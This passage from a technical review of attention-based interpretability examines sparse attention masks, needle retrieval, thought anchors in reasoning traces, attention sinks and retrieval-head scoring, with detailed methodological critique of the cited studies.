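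The choice of contrast prompt affects which heads appear important. In another task, a model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Earlier patching work used prompts ending in 01 as the contrast. Ferrando and Voita found the same important heads for 01 as for the original prompts, presumably because the model still has to pick a number greater than 01. When they used 00 instead, the heads that compare numbers became less important.

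The method does not need contrasting prompts, so it can also be used on ordinary text. In Llama 2 7B, almost all previous-token heads were by far the most important heads in their layers. For the first full stop in a text, nearly all the information stayed in the residual stream, and most layers contributed almost nothing. A graph of attention links alone would show many routes through that position, but not how little they contributed.

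*The Same But Different* (2024), which compares how models handle different languages, uses information flow routes together with a form of patching. It reports that the routes method has the advantage of needing no matched pairs of inputs, but tends to find more generic components and larger circuits. Like rollout, the method doesn't trace what made a head attend where it did, because Ferrando and Voita treat attention weights as constants. It also assigns an importance to every pair of positions, so the computation still grows with the square of the text's length. Applying the same measure only to the blocks that a sparse mask keeps would reduce the computation considerably.

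### A planted fact in Gemma 3 1B

Rosser and colleagues tried to trace routes in a task with a known source. They used RULER, a benchmark that generates long texts with a planted fact, or needle, at a position the experimenter chooses. Each text ends with a question that asks for the needle. When searching for the smallest k, they required Gemma 3 1B to produce two consecutive tokens of the needle.

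Rosser and colleagues show masks for texts of 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens. They report that the path to the needle is still clearly visible with 90–96% of the links gone. For these pictures, they chose the layer and head with the highest kurtosis, a measure of how far a few values stand out from the rest. Because this selects a head with sharp peaks, the pictures are not evidence that a typical head keeps the needle.

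To trace the route through all layers, they used a 1,000-token text with the needle about halfway through and divided it into blocks of 32 tokens. Retrieval succeeded at k = 6 and failed at k = 3. They subtracted the k = 3 mask from the k = 6 mask in every head and drew the remaining links as a layered graph, with red edges for flows from the needle to the output and blue edges for other attention routes.

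The graph contains only attention links. Without residual edges, a block's information can move up a layer only if some head keeps that block's link to itself, which Stream does not guarantee. The direct route in the toy example would break at layer 3 if the head there hadn't kept block 4's link to itself. The edges also carry raw block scores, which are not comparable between queries or heads. Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims for their method, and they leave residual and MLP edges to future work.

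### What the subtraction isolates

The masks in this experiment are less sparse than one would expect from the headline figures. A text of 1,000 tokens fills 32 blocks, so the causal mask permits 528 pairs of query block and key block. At k = 6, the first five query blocks keep all 15 of their permitted pairs and the other 27 keep six each, for a total of 177 pairs, or 34%. At k = 3, the total is 93 pairs, or 18%. Only k = 1 would remove more than 90% of the causal pairs at this length and block size.

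The graph is even denser because it combines four heads per layer. A layer would have 177 pairs if all four heads kept the same blocks, and 492 pairs, or 93% of all pairs, if their blocks overlapped as little as possible.

Subtracting the smaller mask from the larger one leaves just the 84 links per head that k = 6 added only if the larger mask contains every link in the smaller one. It may not, because the hierarchical search divides the text differently for each k. Suppose eight key blocks score 3, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 4 and 5. At k = 1, the search first compares blocks 1 and 5, keeps the first half of the text, and ends with block 1. At k = 2, it compares blocks 1, 3, 5 and 7, keeps blocks 1–2 and 7–8, and ends with blocks 7 and 8, so the two masks share no blocks. With 32 blocks, the difference could contain as many as 159 of the 177 links in a head.

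Exact selection would remove this problem, but only where both runs have the same queries and keys. Because the first three layers are dense, the fourth layer receives the same input in both runs. From the fifth layer on, the inputs differ, so a link can appear in one mask but not the other because an earlier layer's output changed, whether or not the link helps with retrieval.

The subtraction can also remove part of the real route. If a link is necessary for retrieval and has a high score, both runs probably keep it, so subtraction removes it. In the toy example, the failing run might lack only the last link of the relayed route, from block 4 to block 3. Subtraction would then show that link but remove the two that brought the fact to block 3. The failure at k = 3 also might not involve the needle, since the smaller mask may have damaged how the model processes the question.

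A red path from the needle to the output is weak evidence on its own, because one would appear by chance. Suppose the masks are nested and the three blocks that k = 6 adds to each late query block are random. Across the 23 pruned layers, with four heads each, the last block would then have an average of eight to nine direct links to the needle's block, and the chance of it having none would be about 1 in 8,500.

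A narrower comparison would help. If retrieval also fails at k = 5, subtracting the k = 5 masks would leave only 27 links per head when the masks are nested, a third as many as before. Another option is to keep k fixed and change the needle, much as Ferrando and Voita changed the names in a sentence. This would keep the amount of pruning the same, although their results with 01 and 00 show that the outcome can depend heavily on the replacement.

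### Routes that the architecture rules out

Most layers in Gemma 3 1B cannot attend far back in a long text. A copy of the model's configuration on Hugging Face lists a sliding window of 512 tokens and makes only every sixth layer global (the 6th, 12th, 18th and 24th). In the other 22 local layers, each token can attend only to itself and the 511 tokens before it.

Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that changing the ratio of local to global layers had minimal effect on perplexity, even at seven to one. Having mostly local layers helps tracing considerably, because only 16 of the model's 104 heads, those in global layers, can have a link longer than 511 tokens. A route can contain at most four such links. The 22 local layers together can move information at most 11,242 tokens. In a text of 20,000 tokens, information from a needle in the first 8,700 or so must therefore use at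 least one link in a global layer to reach the end.

The three dense layers also hide less of the information flow here than they might in other models, because all three are local and can move information at most 1,533 tokens without it showing in the masks.

The local attention window hardly constrains the route graph in the 1,000-token experiment. A needle halfway through the text is about 500 tokens from the end, just within a local layer's window, so almost any layer could have moved its information to the end directly. A 10,000-token text with an early needle would have been a much clearer test, because only a few heads could have attended across that distance.

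The window also affects what a pruning percentage means. At 20,000 tokens, even without pruning, a local layer skips about 95% of the links the causal mask would permit. If pruning removes 96% of causal pairs in a global layer, k is about 13. If Stream accounts for the window, a local layer at the same k keeps 13 of the 17 blocks in its window, so pruning removes only about a quarter of the links that layer would otherwise compute. Separate percentages for local and global layers would be more informative than a single figure.

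Current models impose similar limits. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a 32-layer model with 27 local layers, each with a window of 128 tokens, and five global layers, so any route through it has at most five long steps. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a 52-layer model with three local layers, each with a window of 2,048 tokens, for every global layer. Its 13 global layers would give a researcher many more long routes to consider.

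### Late needles and a fixed k

When Rosser and colleagues varied the needle's depth in pruned runs, retrieval held up best for early needles as texts grew longer. It weakened for needles toward the end, with failures above 8,000 tokens. This differs from the pattern often seen in language models, which retrieve facts from the beginning and end of a long text better than facts from the middle.

They attribute this to uneven pruning. Because of the causal mask, later query blocks can attend to more key blocks, but k is the same for all of them. A text of 8,000 tokens has 250 blocks. If k is 25, query block 30 keeps 25 of the 30 blocks it can attend to, or 83%, while the last query block keeps 25 of 250, or 10%.

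This explanation is probably incomplete. The question always comes at the end, so the blocks that attend to the needle lose the same share of their links wherever the needle is. The difference must arise elsewhere, perhaps in the blocks that contain the needle. An early needle's tokens can still attend to nearly all the text before them, unlike a late needle's. But it isn't obvious why a short planted sentence would depend on distant text. In the local layers, each query block can attend to at most 17 blocks, so if Stream takes the sliding window into account, k = 25 removes nothing there and all the damage must come from the four global layers.

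It's also unclear how much pruning these runs involved. Rosser and colleagues set k through a parameter s, which they call effective sparsity:

k = ⌊1 + (T/b − 1) × s⌋

Here T is the length of the text, b is the block size, and the brackets mean rounding down. For 8,000 tokens, blocks of 32 and s = 0.1, this gives k = 25. In the formula, a larger s gives a larger k and therefore less pruning, but the accompanying text says a larger s means more pruning. It reports the failures for s of 0.1 or more.

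If the formula is right, retrieval failed when the model kept more of its links. If the text is right and s is the share of blocks removed, retrieval failed with only a tenth of the blocks removed, which is hard to reconcile with success at 96% pruning. The results would be most consistent if the formula is right and the failures occurred at s of 0.1 or less, but this is a guess.

Rosser and colleagues suggest letting k vary. If each query block kept a tenth of the blocks it can attend to, block 30 would keep 3 and the last block would still keep 25. This would even out the share each block keeps, but early blocks would lose far more than they do now. Keeping enough key blocks to hold, say, 90% of each query block's attention weight could adapt better. But applying this rule exactly would require the total weight of the omitted blocks, and therefore the full set of scores that Stream avoids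 computing.

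## What do sparse maps show in long reasoning traces?

In a retrieval task, the experimenter plants the fact and so knows where a correct route should start. A reasoning trace, the working a model writes out before it answers, has no planted fact. It often runs to thousands of tokens, and any sentence in it might affect what comes later. Judging a sparse map of the trace therefore requires independent evidence about which sentences mattered.

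Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for that evidence in *Thought Anchors*. They call a sentence a thought anchor if it has an outsized influence on the reasoning that follows. Their main model was DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, which has 1,920 attention heads. They chose ten problems that the model solves 25–75% of the time, all from MATH, a set of difficult mathematics questions. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories, including plan generation, fact retrieval, active computation, self-checking and uncertainty management (which includes backtracking).

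### Interventions on a sentence

The first of their three measures is resampling. The model rewrites the trace 100 times from the start of a given sentence, and 100 times from just after it. Bogdan and colleagues discard rewrites in which the new sentence means much the same as the original. They then compare the final answers using the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

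D = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a without the original sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. In a hypothetical case with two possible answers, where the correct one appears in 30% of runs without the sentence and 60% with it, D is 0.18. Bogdan and colleagues call D the sentence's counterfactual importance.

Sentences that generate plans or manage uncertainty scored higher than those that retrieve facts or carry out computations. An older method, which cuts the trace off after each sentence and forces an immediate answer, ranked computation highest. In one problem that shows why the two methods differ, the model has to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number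 to decimal instead, and the share of correct final answers rises sharply. The older method misses this because it forces an answer right after sentence 13, before the model has done the conversion.

The second measure, attention suppression, keeps the text fixed. Bogdan and colleagues block all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measure how much the model's predictions change at each later token. In the same problem, suppressing attention to the first sentence to express doubt about "20 bits" strongly affected the sentence that arrived at 19 and the one that explained the discrepancy.

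Both measures are causal, since each changes something and records the result, but they answer different questions. Resampling captures a sentence's total effect, including its effect through whatever the model writes next. Suppression aims at the direct effect on text that already exists. Each has a weakness:

- Resampling can give a low score to a step that the model used but could have done without. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a Boolean expression that a strong model evaluates correctly whichever step it resumes from.
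- Suppression gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. It can also pick up simple copying. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, in *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, removed sentences from traces about invented court cases and found some strong long-range effects between sentences that shared much of their wording. They suspect that induction heads explain several of these.

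### Column scores and kurtosis

The third measure uses only attention maps. For each head, Bogdan and colleagues average the token-level weights between every two sentences, which gives a map with one row and one column per sentence. A sentence's column score is the average of the entries below the diagonal in its column, which are the attention it receives from later sentences. They count only pairs at least four sentences apart so that nearby text doesn't dominate.

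A head that attends to a few sentences much more than to the rest has a peaked profile of column scores. Kurtosis measures this. If x is a column score and m is the mean score,

kurtosis = mean[(x − m)⁴] / (mean[(x − m)²])²

The fourth power gives outliers a large influence. The invented profiles below come from a trace of nine blocks. The last block has no score because no text follows it.

| Head | Column scores, blocks 1 to 8 | Kurtosis |
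| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 0.09, 0.11, 0.10, 0.12, 0.10, 0.11, 0.09, 0.12 | 1.6 |
| Peaked | 0.05, 0.05, 0.50, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 6.1 |
| Barely peaked | 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 6.1 |

The last two heads have the same kurtosis, although one puts ten times as much attention on block 3 as on any other block and the other puts only 10% more there. This is because kurtosis describes the shape of a profile regardless of its scale. Its maximum also grows with the number of blocks, from about 90 for a trace of 3,000 tokens to about 310 for one of 10,000 with 32-token blocks, so values from traces of different lengths are not directly comparable.

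Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads. Heads' kurtosis was fairly stable across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between one half of the problems and the other. The top 16 heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their column scores. The average was 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of the agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

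These heads attended most to sentences involving plan generation, uncertainty management and self-checking. Other groups have found similar patterns. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) adds up the attention each step gets from later steps and reports that most peaks in this total occurred at steps such as planning and self-verification. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports many planning and self-reflective sentences among the anchors it found in a 7-billion-parameter model.

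To test whether receiver heads matter, Bogdan and colleagues disabled them and compared the result with disabling other heads from the same layers. Baseline accuracy on 32 problems was 64%. With 512 heads disabled, it fell to 28% for receiver heads and 37% for the controls, a statistically significant difference. With 256 disabled, the figures were 49% and 53%, with widely overlapping confidence intervals, and with 128 neither group differed significantly from the baseline. The layer-matched controls are a strength, and *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) requires both matched controls and testing on data not used to choose the heads. But the difference appeared only when more than a quarter of the model's heads were disabled. The test also doesn't show that the particular sentences receiver heads attend to are important, since a head can matter to reasoning even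 if those sentences do not.

### How well the measures agree

Bogdan and colleagues compared the measures on how much a sentence affects later sentences. The table gives mean rank correlations over the 20 traces.

| Measures | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Receiver-head score and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head score and suppression | 0.19 |
| Suppression and resampling | 0.20 |

The last figure rises to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. All the correlations are reliably above zero, and some disagreement is expected because resampling is noisy and the measures cover different kinds of effect. Bogdan and colleagues consider the shared structure surprisingly strong, but a correlation of 0.22 means that one ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. None of these comparisons uses a sentence's effect on the final answer.

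JeaniceK and colleagues measured a similar correlation, 0.23, between attention and counterfactual importance in their court cases. They averaged over whole attention maps and found that recent sentences got most of the attention, while most anchors got less than average. Their study was a five-day student project on a small sample, so it adds only a little evidence.

### Stream on reasoning traces

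Rosser and colleagues asked whether the same anchors still appear after most of the attention map is removed. They followed the earlier design but used a much smaller model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-1.5B. They ran it ten times on each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and picked ten problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. They split the traces into chunks of 32 tokens, to match Stream's blocks, and GPT-4o assigned each chunk one category.

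Rosser and colleagues report that, in traces of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, peaks in the column scores stayed visible with 97–99% of links pruned. They also plotted column scores for the categories at 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, but describe the results only for "longer" and "shorter" traces.

| Traces | Categories at the peaks |
| --- | --- |
| All lengths | Problem setup, final answer emission |
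| Longer | Plan generation, uncertainty management, self-checking |
| Shorter | Active computation |

The longer traces match what Bogdan and colleagues found. The shorter ones do not, because their peaks fall on active computation, which got very little attention from receiver heads in the 14B model. This may be partly because active computation is common. It made up a third of the sentences in the original study, and Rosser and colleagues report a similar distribution, so a randomly placed peak would often land on it.

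It's also unclear how much of this result depends on the sparse masks. Rosser and colleagues chose candidate receiver heads by the kurtosis of block averages and then ran Stream on those heads. The averages appear to come from full attention, in which case the masks confirmed peaks already visible in the dense maps. This is a reasonable check on the pruning, but it doesn't show that someone with only the masks would have found the same heads.

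### Peaks that need no anchor

Rosser and colleagues doubt the peaks at the two ends of the trace. They attribute the peak at problem setup to attention sinks, which are positions (usually the first token) that draw a lot of attention weight but contribute little content. They attribute the peak at the final answer to blocks attending to nearby text. A chunk near the end has only a few chunks after it, so its column score is an average over close neighbours. The original study largely avoided this by skipping nearby pairs and leaving out everything after the model had settled on an answer, but Rosser and colleagues don't describe doing either.

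Column scores favour the start of a trace even without an attention sink. If a head spreads its attention evenly over everything so far in a trace of 100 blocks, the first block's column score is 0.042 and the 99th block's is 0.010, because early queries have fewer blocks to divide their attention among. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this bias and an opposite one, which favours late sentences because the sentences that attend to them are nearby. They found no sign that either bias invalidated their results, but their only correction for position was to skip nearby pairs.

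Pruning makes this problem worse because it leaves few links. A trace of 3,000 tokens has 94 blocks and 4,465 permitted pairs of blocks. If 3% of those pairs survive, each query block keeps between one and two key blocks. If the 3% is instead a share of the full map, including the half that the causal mask rules out, each keeps about three. A trace of 10,000 tokens with 99% pruning gives nearly the same figures. A head that keeps the first block and the query block's own text therefore has room for one anchor at most.

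The test for a successful run is also weaker here than in the retrieval task, where the two matching tokens came from the planted fact. In the middle of a calculation, the next two tokens may depend mostly on the current line. A model can probably continue "6 × 16 =" correctly without access to the plan that led to it, so a match is weak evidence that the mask preserved the reasoning.

Fixed chunks also make the categories less distinct. Sentences in the original study averaged 29 tokens, so if the smaller model writes sentences of similar length, a 32-token chunk will usually contain the end of one and the start of another. A plan and the calculation that follows it can end up in the same chunk, and GPT-4o has to pick one label for both.

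Rosser and colleagues found different receiver heads at different trace lengths, and had more trouble identifying them as traces got longer. This is the most serious problem for the anchor interpretation, because if receiver heads had a fixed role in reasoning, we would expect at least some of them to reappear. Rosser and colleagues say their results need further support. They also did not resample or suppress any of the anchors in their sparse maps.

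### Later causal tests

*ATTNPO* (2026) provides the best evidence that attention can pick out important steps. It scores each step by how much the final solution attends to it, using the single head that best separates essential steps from redundant ones on a set of examples. On AIME24 mathematics competition problems, deleting the top-scoring 30% of steps reduced the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct, while deleting the bottom 30% made little difference.

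This supports a narrower claim than the one about thought anchors, because the head was chosen for its ability to rank steps and the attention comes only from the final solution, not from all later text. High-scoring steps may also include some that state the answer, which the solution could copy. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) first removed steps that stated the answer. They then deleted other steps one at a time from traces by five reasoning models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, as long as the model could still reach the right answer.

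They compared three orders for deleting steps. One used gradients, which estimate how strongly each step affects later ones, another used the judgment of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the third was random. An order that left a smaller share of steps at the end had better identified which steps could be removed.

| Order of deletion | Share of steps left |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient influence | 18–31% |
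| Random | 22–33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31–43% |

Ordering by gradients beat random ordering in nine of ten combinations of model and dataset, but only by about 2.5 percentage points on average. Trial and error accounted for most of the result. Gradients follow influence through the whole network, so if they add this little, attention weights alone would probably not do much better.

Other studies reach different conclusions about which sentences matter most. In the court cases, JeaniceK and colleagues found that anchors were mostly fact retrieval. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) measures the counterfactual importance of short spans in solutions to school-level word problems, and calculations score far higher than setup. Which sentences matter most depends on the task and the measure, so planning sentences at the peaks of a sparse map are weak evidence that the map has found the important ones.

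### Monitoring a chain of thought

Rosser and colleagues suggest that their method could make it easier to monitor chains of thought, that is, to check a model's reasoning for errors or signs of misbehaviour. A sparse map would help if it showed a reviewer which sentences drove a decision.

One difficulty is that the influence may be spread over many links instead of a few strong ones. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies Qwen3-235B, a far larger model, on tasks where adding meaningless filler tokens before the answer improves accuracy. In four-digit multiplication, preventing the last stretch of filler from attending to any one part of the prompt changed accuracy by at most one or two points. The benefit was spread over many positions, with no dominant attention pathway. A map that keeps three blocks per query would be a poor guide to a computation like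 this, though filler isn't ordinary reasoning.

Another limitation is that a sentence has no column score when the model has just written it, because the score depends on attention from later text. Nikankin and colleagues instead trained small classifiers on the model's activations. These classifiers identified important steps with at least 80% accuracy before the model had written later steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached at most 60% when judging from the text.

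Researchers who use attention for monitoring don't always trust the raw scores. To detect hallucinations, *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) measures how much the final answer attends to each step. It warns against simply discarding steps with low scores, and uses the scores to train a more stable representation.

Attention maps still take much less compute than resampling, which *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) argues is necessary for interpreting a model's reasoning. For a trace of 144 sentences, resampling each sentence 100 times produces 14,400 partial traces, or roughly 30 million tokens. One could use a sparse map to pick a few sentences and resample only those. But with a correlation of 0.22 between attention and influence, and assuming roughly normal scores, the top tenth of sentences by attention would include only about 18% of the top tenth by influence, compared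 with 10% for a random choice.

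## When do attention weights and information flow come apart?

Before most of the work on large transformers began, researchers were already arguing over whether attention explains a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer. They found that attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights often produced nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the trained model would not produce those altered weights, and that one output can have several valid explanations. They also found that some of the test tasks hardly needed attention. On a news dataset, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) only from 0.964 to 0.960.

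In transformers, we can say more exactly where the gap between weight and influence comes from.

### The size of the value

A head's output at position i is a weighted sum with one term for each position j it reads:

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here α_ij is the attention weight, x_j is the vector at position j, W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices, and b_V is a constant vector that some models add. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed norm-based analysis, which measures each term by its Euclidean length, α‖f(x)‖, instead of by α alone. By this measure, a weight of 0.1 on a value of length 5 contributes 0.5, more than the 0.09 from a weight of 0.9 on a value of length 0.1.

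Kobayashi and colleagues tested the idea on BERT, an older Google model that reads text in both directions. In a typical head, the length of f(x) varied by about 22% around its average, which would distort a map only mildly. The large distortions occurred at particular tokens. Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads put a lot of weight on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. They found that this token contributed little, because heads that gave it more weight tended to have shorter vectors there. The table shows the rank correlation between weight and length.

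| Token | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Start-of-input token | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

For ordinary words, attention weight and vector length were nearly unrelated, and a map of weights is less misleading for them than for special tokens. But common words had shorter vectors than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), and attention weights showed no such pattern. A head that attends equally to "the" and to a surname probably gets more of its output from the surname.

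Stream selects blocks by query-key scores and does not use the values. Suppose the two keys in the example above are in different blocks and k is 1. Stream keeps the key with weight 0.9, and the softmax rescales that weight to 1. The retained mass is 90%, but the length of the head's output drops from about 0.5 to 0.1.

Length also doesn't account for direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other out both look important. Ferrando and Voita's proximity measure partly avoids this by comparing each vector with the sum.

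### Why heads attend to the first token

In decoder models, where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, the token with a large weight and a small value is usually the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that its keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens, but it still gets high scores because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries. Such attention sinks are very common in large models. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

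One reason a large attention weight can carry little information is that softmax weights must add up to one, so a head must attend somewhere even when it has nothing to contribute. If it attends almost entirely to a position whose value vector is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the beginning-of-text token otherwise. Among the value vectors they plotted, the apostrophe had the longest and the beginning-of-text token had the shortest.

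*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies an artificial task in which the model must act after a trigger and do nothing otherwise. It proves that a one-layer softmax model can bring its error to zero only by putting nearly all its attention on a fixed sink token at every position without a trigger. The result depends on the softmax, and sinks disappear when it is replaced with ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to one. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) adds that a head with all its weight on the sink outputs exactly zero only if the sink's value vector is zero.

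Barbero and colleagues also offer a reason for so many heads to be idle. Each attention layer mixes the vectors at different positions, and too much mixing makes them too similar to be useful. They derive an upper limit on how much a change to one input token can affect a later position in the top layer. As in attention rollout, the calculation multiplies the weights along each route and adds the products. If a head puts 80% of its weight on the sink, the other tokens share the remaining 20%, so a route through three such heads contributes at most 0.2³ = 0.008, ignoring residual connections.

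The evidence for this account is suggestive. When Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model when they also removed the beginning-of-text token. However, removing that token can damage a model in other ways. In a small model they had trained with the token always first, removing it raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A cleaner experiment compared small models trained on the same amount of text but with different context lengths. Sinks hardly formed at 128 tokens and became common at longer lengths, while all the models reached similar losses. The over-mixing account predicts this, but a longer context also contains more irrelevant tokens that an idle head has to avoid attending to.

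The first token attends only to itself, because the causal mask hides everything after it. If every text starts with the same special token, that token's keys and values are the same for every prompt, so attending to it can't bring in anything specific to the text. The attention weight on it still depends on the text, and affects how much the other tokens contribute. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that even small sink values matter, because they add a shared bias to the outputs at all positions. Such a bias could affect the model's answer without carrying any information from the text.

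### What a mask does with a sink

If the mask keeps the sink, the sink takes one of the k places for every query block. Stream is especially likely to keep it because the first block of the text always represents its own branch in the hierarchical search. Stream therefore scores that block directly in every round it remains in the search, but can miss a high-scoring block elsewhere. In an idle head, the kept links to the sink form routes from the start of the text that carry almost no information.

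Grouping tokens into blocks makes idle heads harder to spot. The first 32-token block contains the sink and 31 other tokens, which may include the beginning of the question. A kept link to this block looks the same in the mask whether the head is idle or taking information from the question. This is why the peaks at problem setup in Rosser and colleagues' reasoning traces are hard to interpret.

Dropping the sink can do more damage. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a sink with a value of zero, and 0.01 on each of ten other keys. Without the sink, the softmax raises each of the ten weights to 0.1, so the head's output becomes ten times as large. Barbero and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models restricted to a sliding window need to keep sink tokens to perform well. An idle head would normally score the sink highest, but if one query in a block scores other keys highly,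 the sink can be dropped for every query in that block.

A simple safeguard would be to keep the first block in every pruned run, in addition to the k chosen blocks, and to leave it out when drawing routes. But leaving it out would also hide cases where a head really reads from the first block, which would then need a token-level check.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the sink token can be essential to a model even if many of the heads that attend to it are expendable, and asks whether those heads can be pruned safely. If they can, removing a whole idle head would be safer than removing only its link to the sink, because a removed head writes nothing.

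### Signals spread over many links

A head can also move information without any strong links. Suppose a head gives 1,000 tokens a weight of 0.001 each, and 100 of those tokens have a value of 1 in some direction while the rest have 0. The head writes 0.1 in that direction, which is the fraction of tokens with a value of 1. This could be a useful signal, for example about a document's topic or tone, but no single link contributes more than 0.001 to it.

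With k = 6 and 32-token blocks, the mask keeps 192 of the 1,000 tokens, and the softmax raises their weights to about 0.005. The head then writes 0.31 if those 192 include 60 of the marked tokens, and 0 if they include none. But if all 1,000 tokens had the same value, the output would not change, because the average of equal numbers is the same however many the mask keeps. The pruned run would then succeed, and the map would show six blocks as the source of a signal that came equally from the whole text.

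Diffuse attention is likely to be more common in long texts. Barbero and colleagues cite a proof that attention cannot stay sharp as texts grow sufficiently longer than those a model was trained on, because the scores stay within a limited range. If a head's scaled scores differ by at most 10, the largest possible weight on one token is

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

where n is the number of tokens. This is 0.96 for 1,000 tokens and 0.18 for 100,000.

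Evidence that models rely on weak links is harder to find. *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, a blog post, describes a toy model that reads one cell of a memory, given the cell's address. Flipping the bit in the correct cell changed the output about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time. In models with a larger memory, the final query barely concentrated on the correct cell for most addresses. Patching the residual stream at one layer and position at a time showed the bit moving from its cell to the output position. The attention map clearly failed to show where the bit came from, but this doesn't establish that many weak links carried it. Earlier heads could have moved the bit to another position, and the final query could have read it from there. The Qwen3-235B multiplication result is better evidence, because no single part of the prompt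 accounted for the benefit of filler tokens.

In other cases, diffuse attention contributes nothing. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 models, each with two layers, one head per layer and 4,051 parameters, to predict the next symbol in groups of three. In every model, one layer had a concentrated attention map and the other a diffuse one. They took the attention output at the last token from a run with a different final symbol and patched it into the original run. Patching both layers changed the prediction by the same amount as patching only the concentrated layer.

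The task partly explains this result. Each group of symbols was independent of the others, so averaging over a long history could not help. The study shows that a diffuse head can be idle, but it provides little evidence about diffuse heads in models that process whole documents. A sparse map shows k blocks for a diffuse head whether the head is idle or carries a signal, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

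### Content that changes on the way

An attention link between two positions can carry something other than the word at the first one, because by the middle layers the vector at a position holds much more than its original token. For example, if an earlier head has brought "Paris" to a position, an MLP there might add "France", and a later head that attends to that position could copy "France". A route traced through the attention maps would show which positions the information passed through, but not that the MLP had changed it.

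A signal can also change strength after the last attention layer, as in Mohammadpour and Franke's models. In their data, each group of symbols has a hidden common cause and two effects, and each effect matches the cause with a fixed probability. With a probability of 0.8, one effect should make the model 80% confident about the cause, and two that agree should make it 94% confident. The concentrated head roughly averages the vectors of the symbols it reads, so a second effect that agrees with the first does not strengthen the signal about the cause.

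Most of the extra confidence comes from the final layer normalisation. Averaging the vectors of two different symbols partly cancels the parts that identify them, which shortens the resulting vector. Layer normalisation then divides by a smaller number, so the signal about the cause grows. The attention map shows that the model read both symbols, but the step that counts them has no attention links.

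### From retrieval heads to LOCOS

Work on retrieval heads shows how much depends on whether a measure is based on what a head reads or what it writes. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for heads that copy a planted fact from a long text. A head counts as copying a token if, when the model generates that token, the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token inside the planted fact. The head's retrieval score is the share of the fact's tokens that it copies.

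Only 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, and roughly half or more scored zero. When Wu and colleagues disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, retrieval performance fell below 50 out of 100 in every model, while disabling random heads had much less effect. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token. So in a retrieval task, a link to the sink can be a sign that retrieval has failed.

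The retrieval score only counts literal copying. Suppose a text says that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question asks who lives in Paris. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", which scores zero because the two tokens differ. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, introduced a method called LOCOS that scores heads by what they write toward the answer. For each head and each source position, it computes

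φ = α (u · W_O v)

where v is the value vector at that position and u is the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of the correct answer token. In their illustration, one head attends to "Eiffel Tower" with a weight of 0.30 but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", so φ is about 0. Another has a weight of only 0.08 and a φ of 1.3.

LOCOS adds up φ over the planted fact and subtracts the total for the rest of the text, scaled down to the fact's length. For example, if a 20-token fact contributes 1.5 and the other 1,980 tokens contribute 9.9, the score is 1.5 − 9.9 × 20/1,980 = 1.4. The subtraction removes contributions that are the same everywhere. The final score is the average over many answer tokens.

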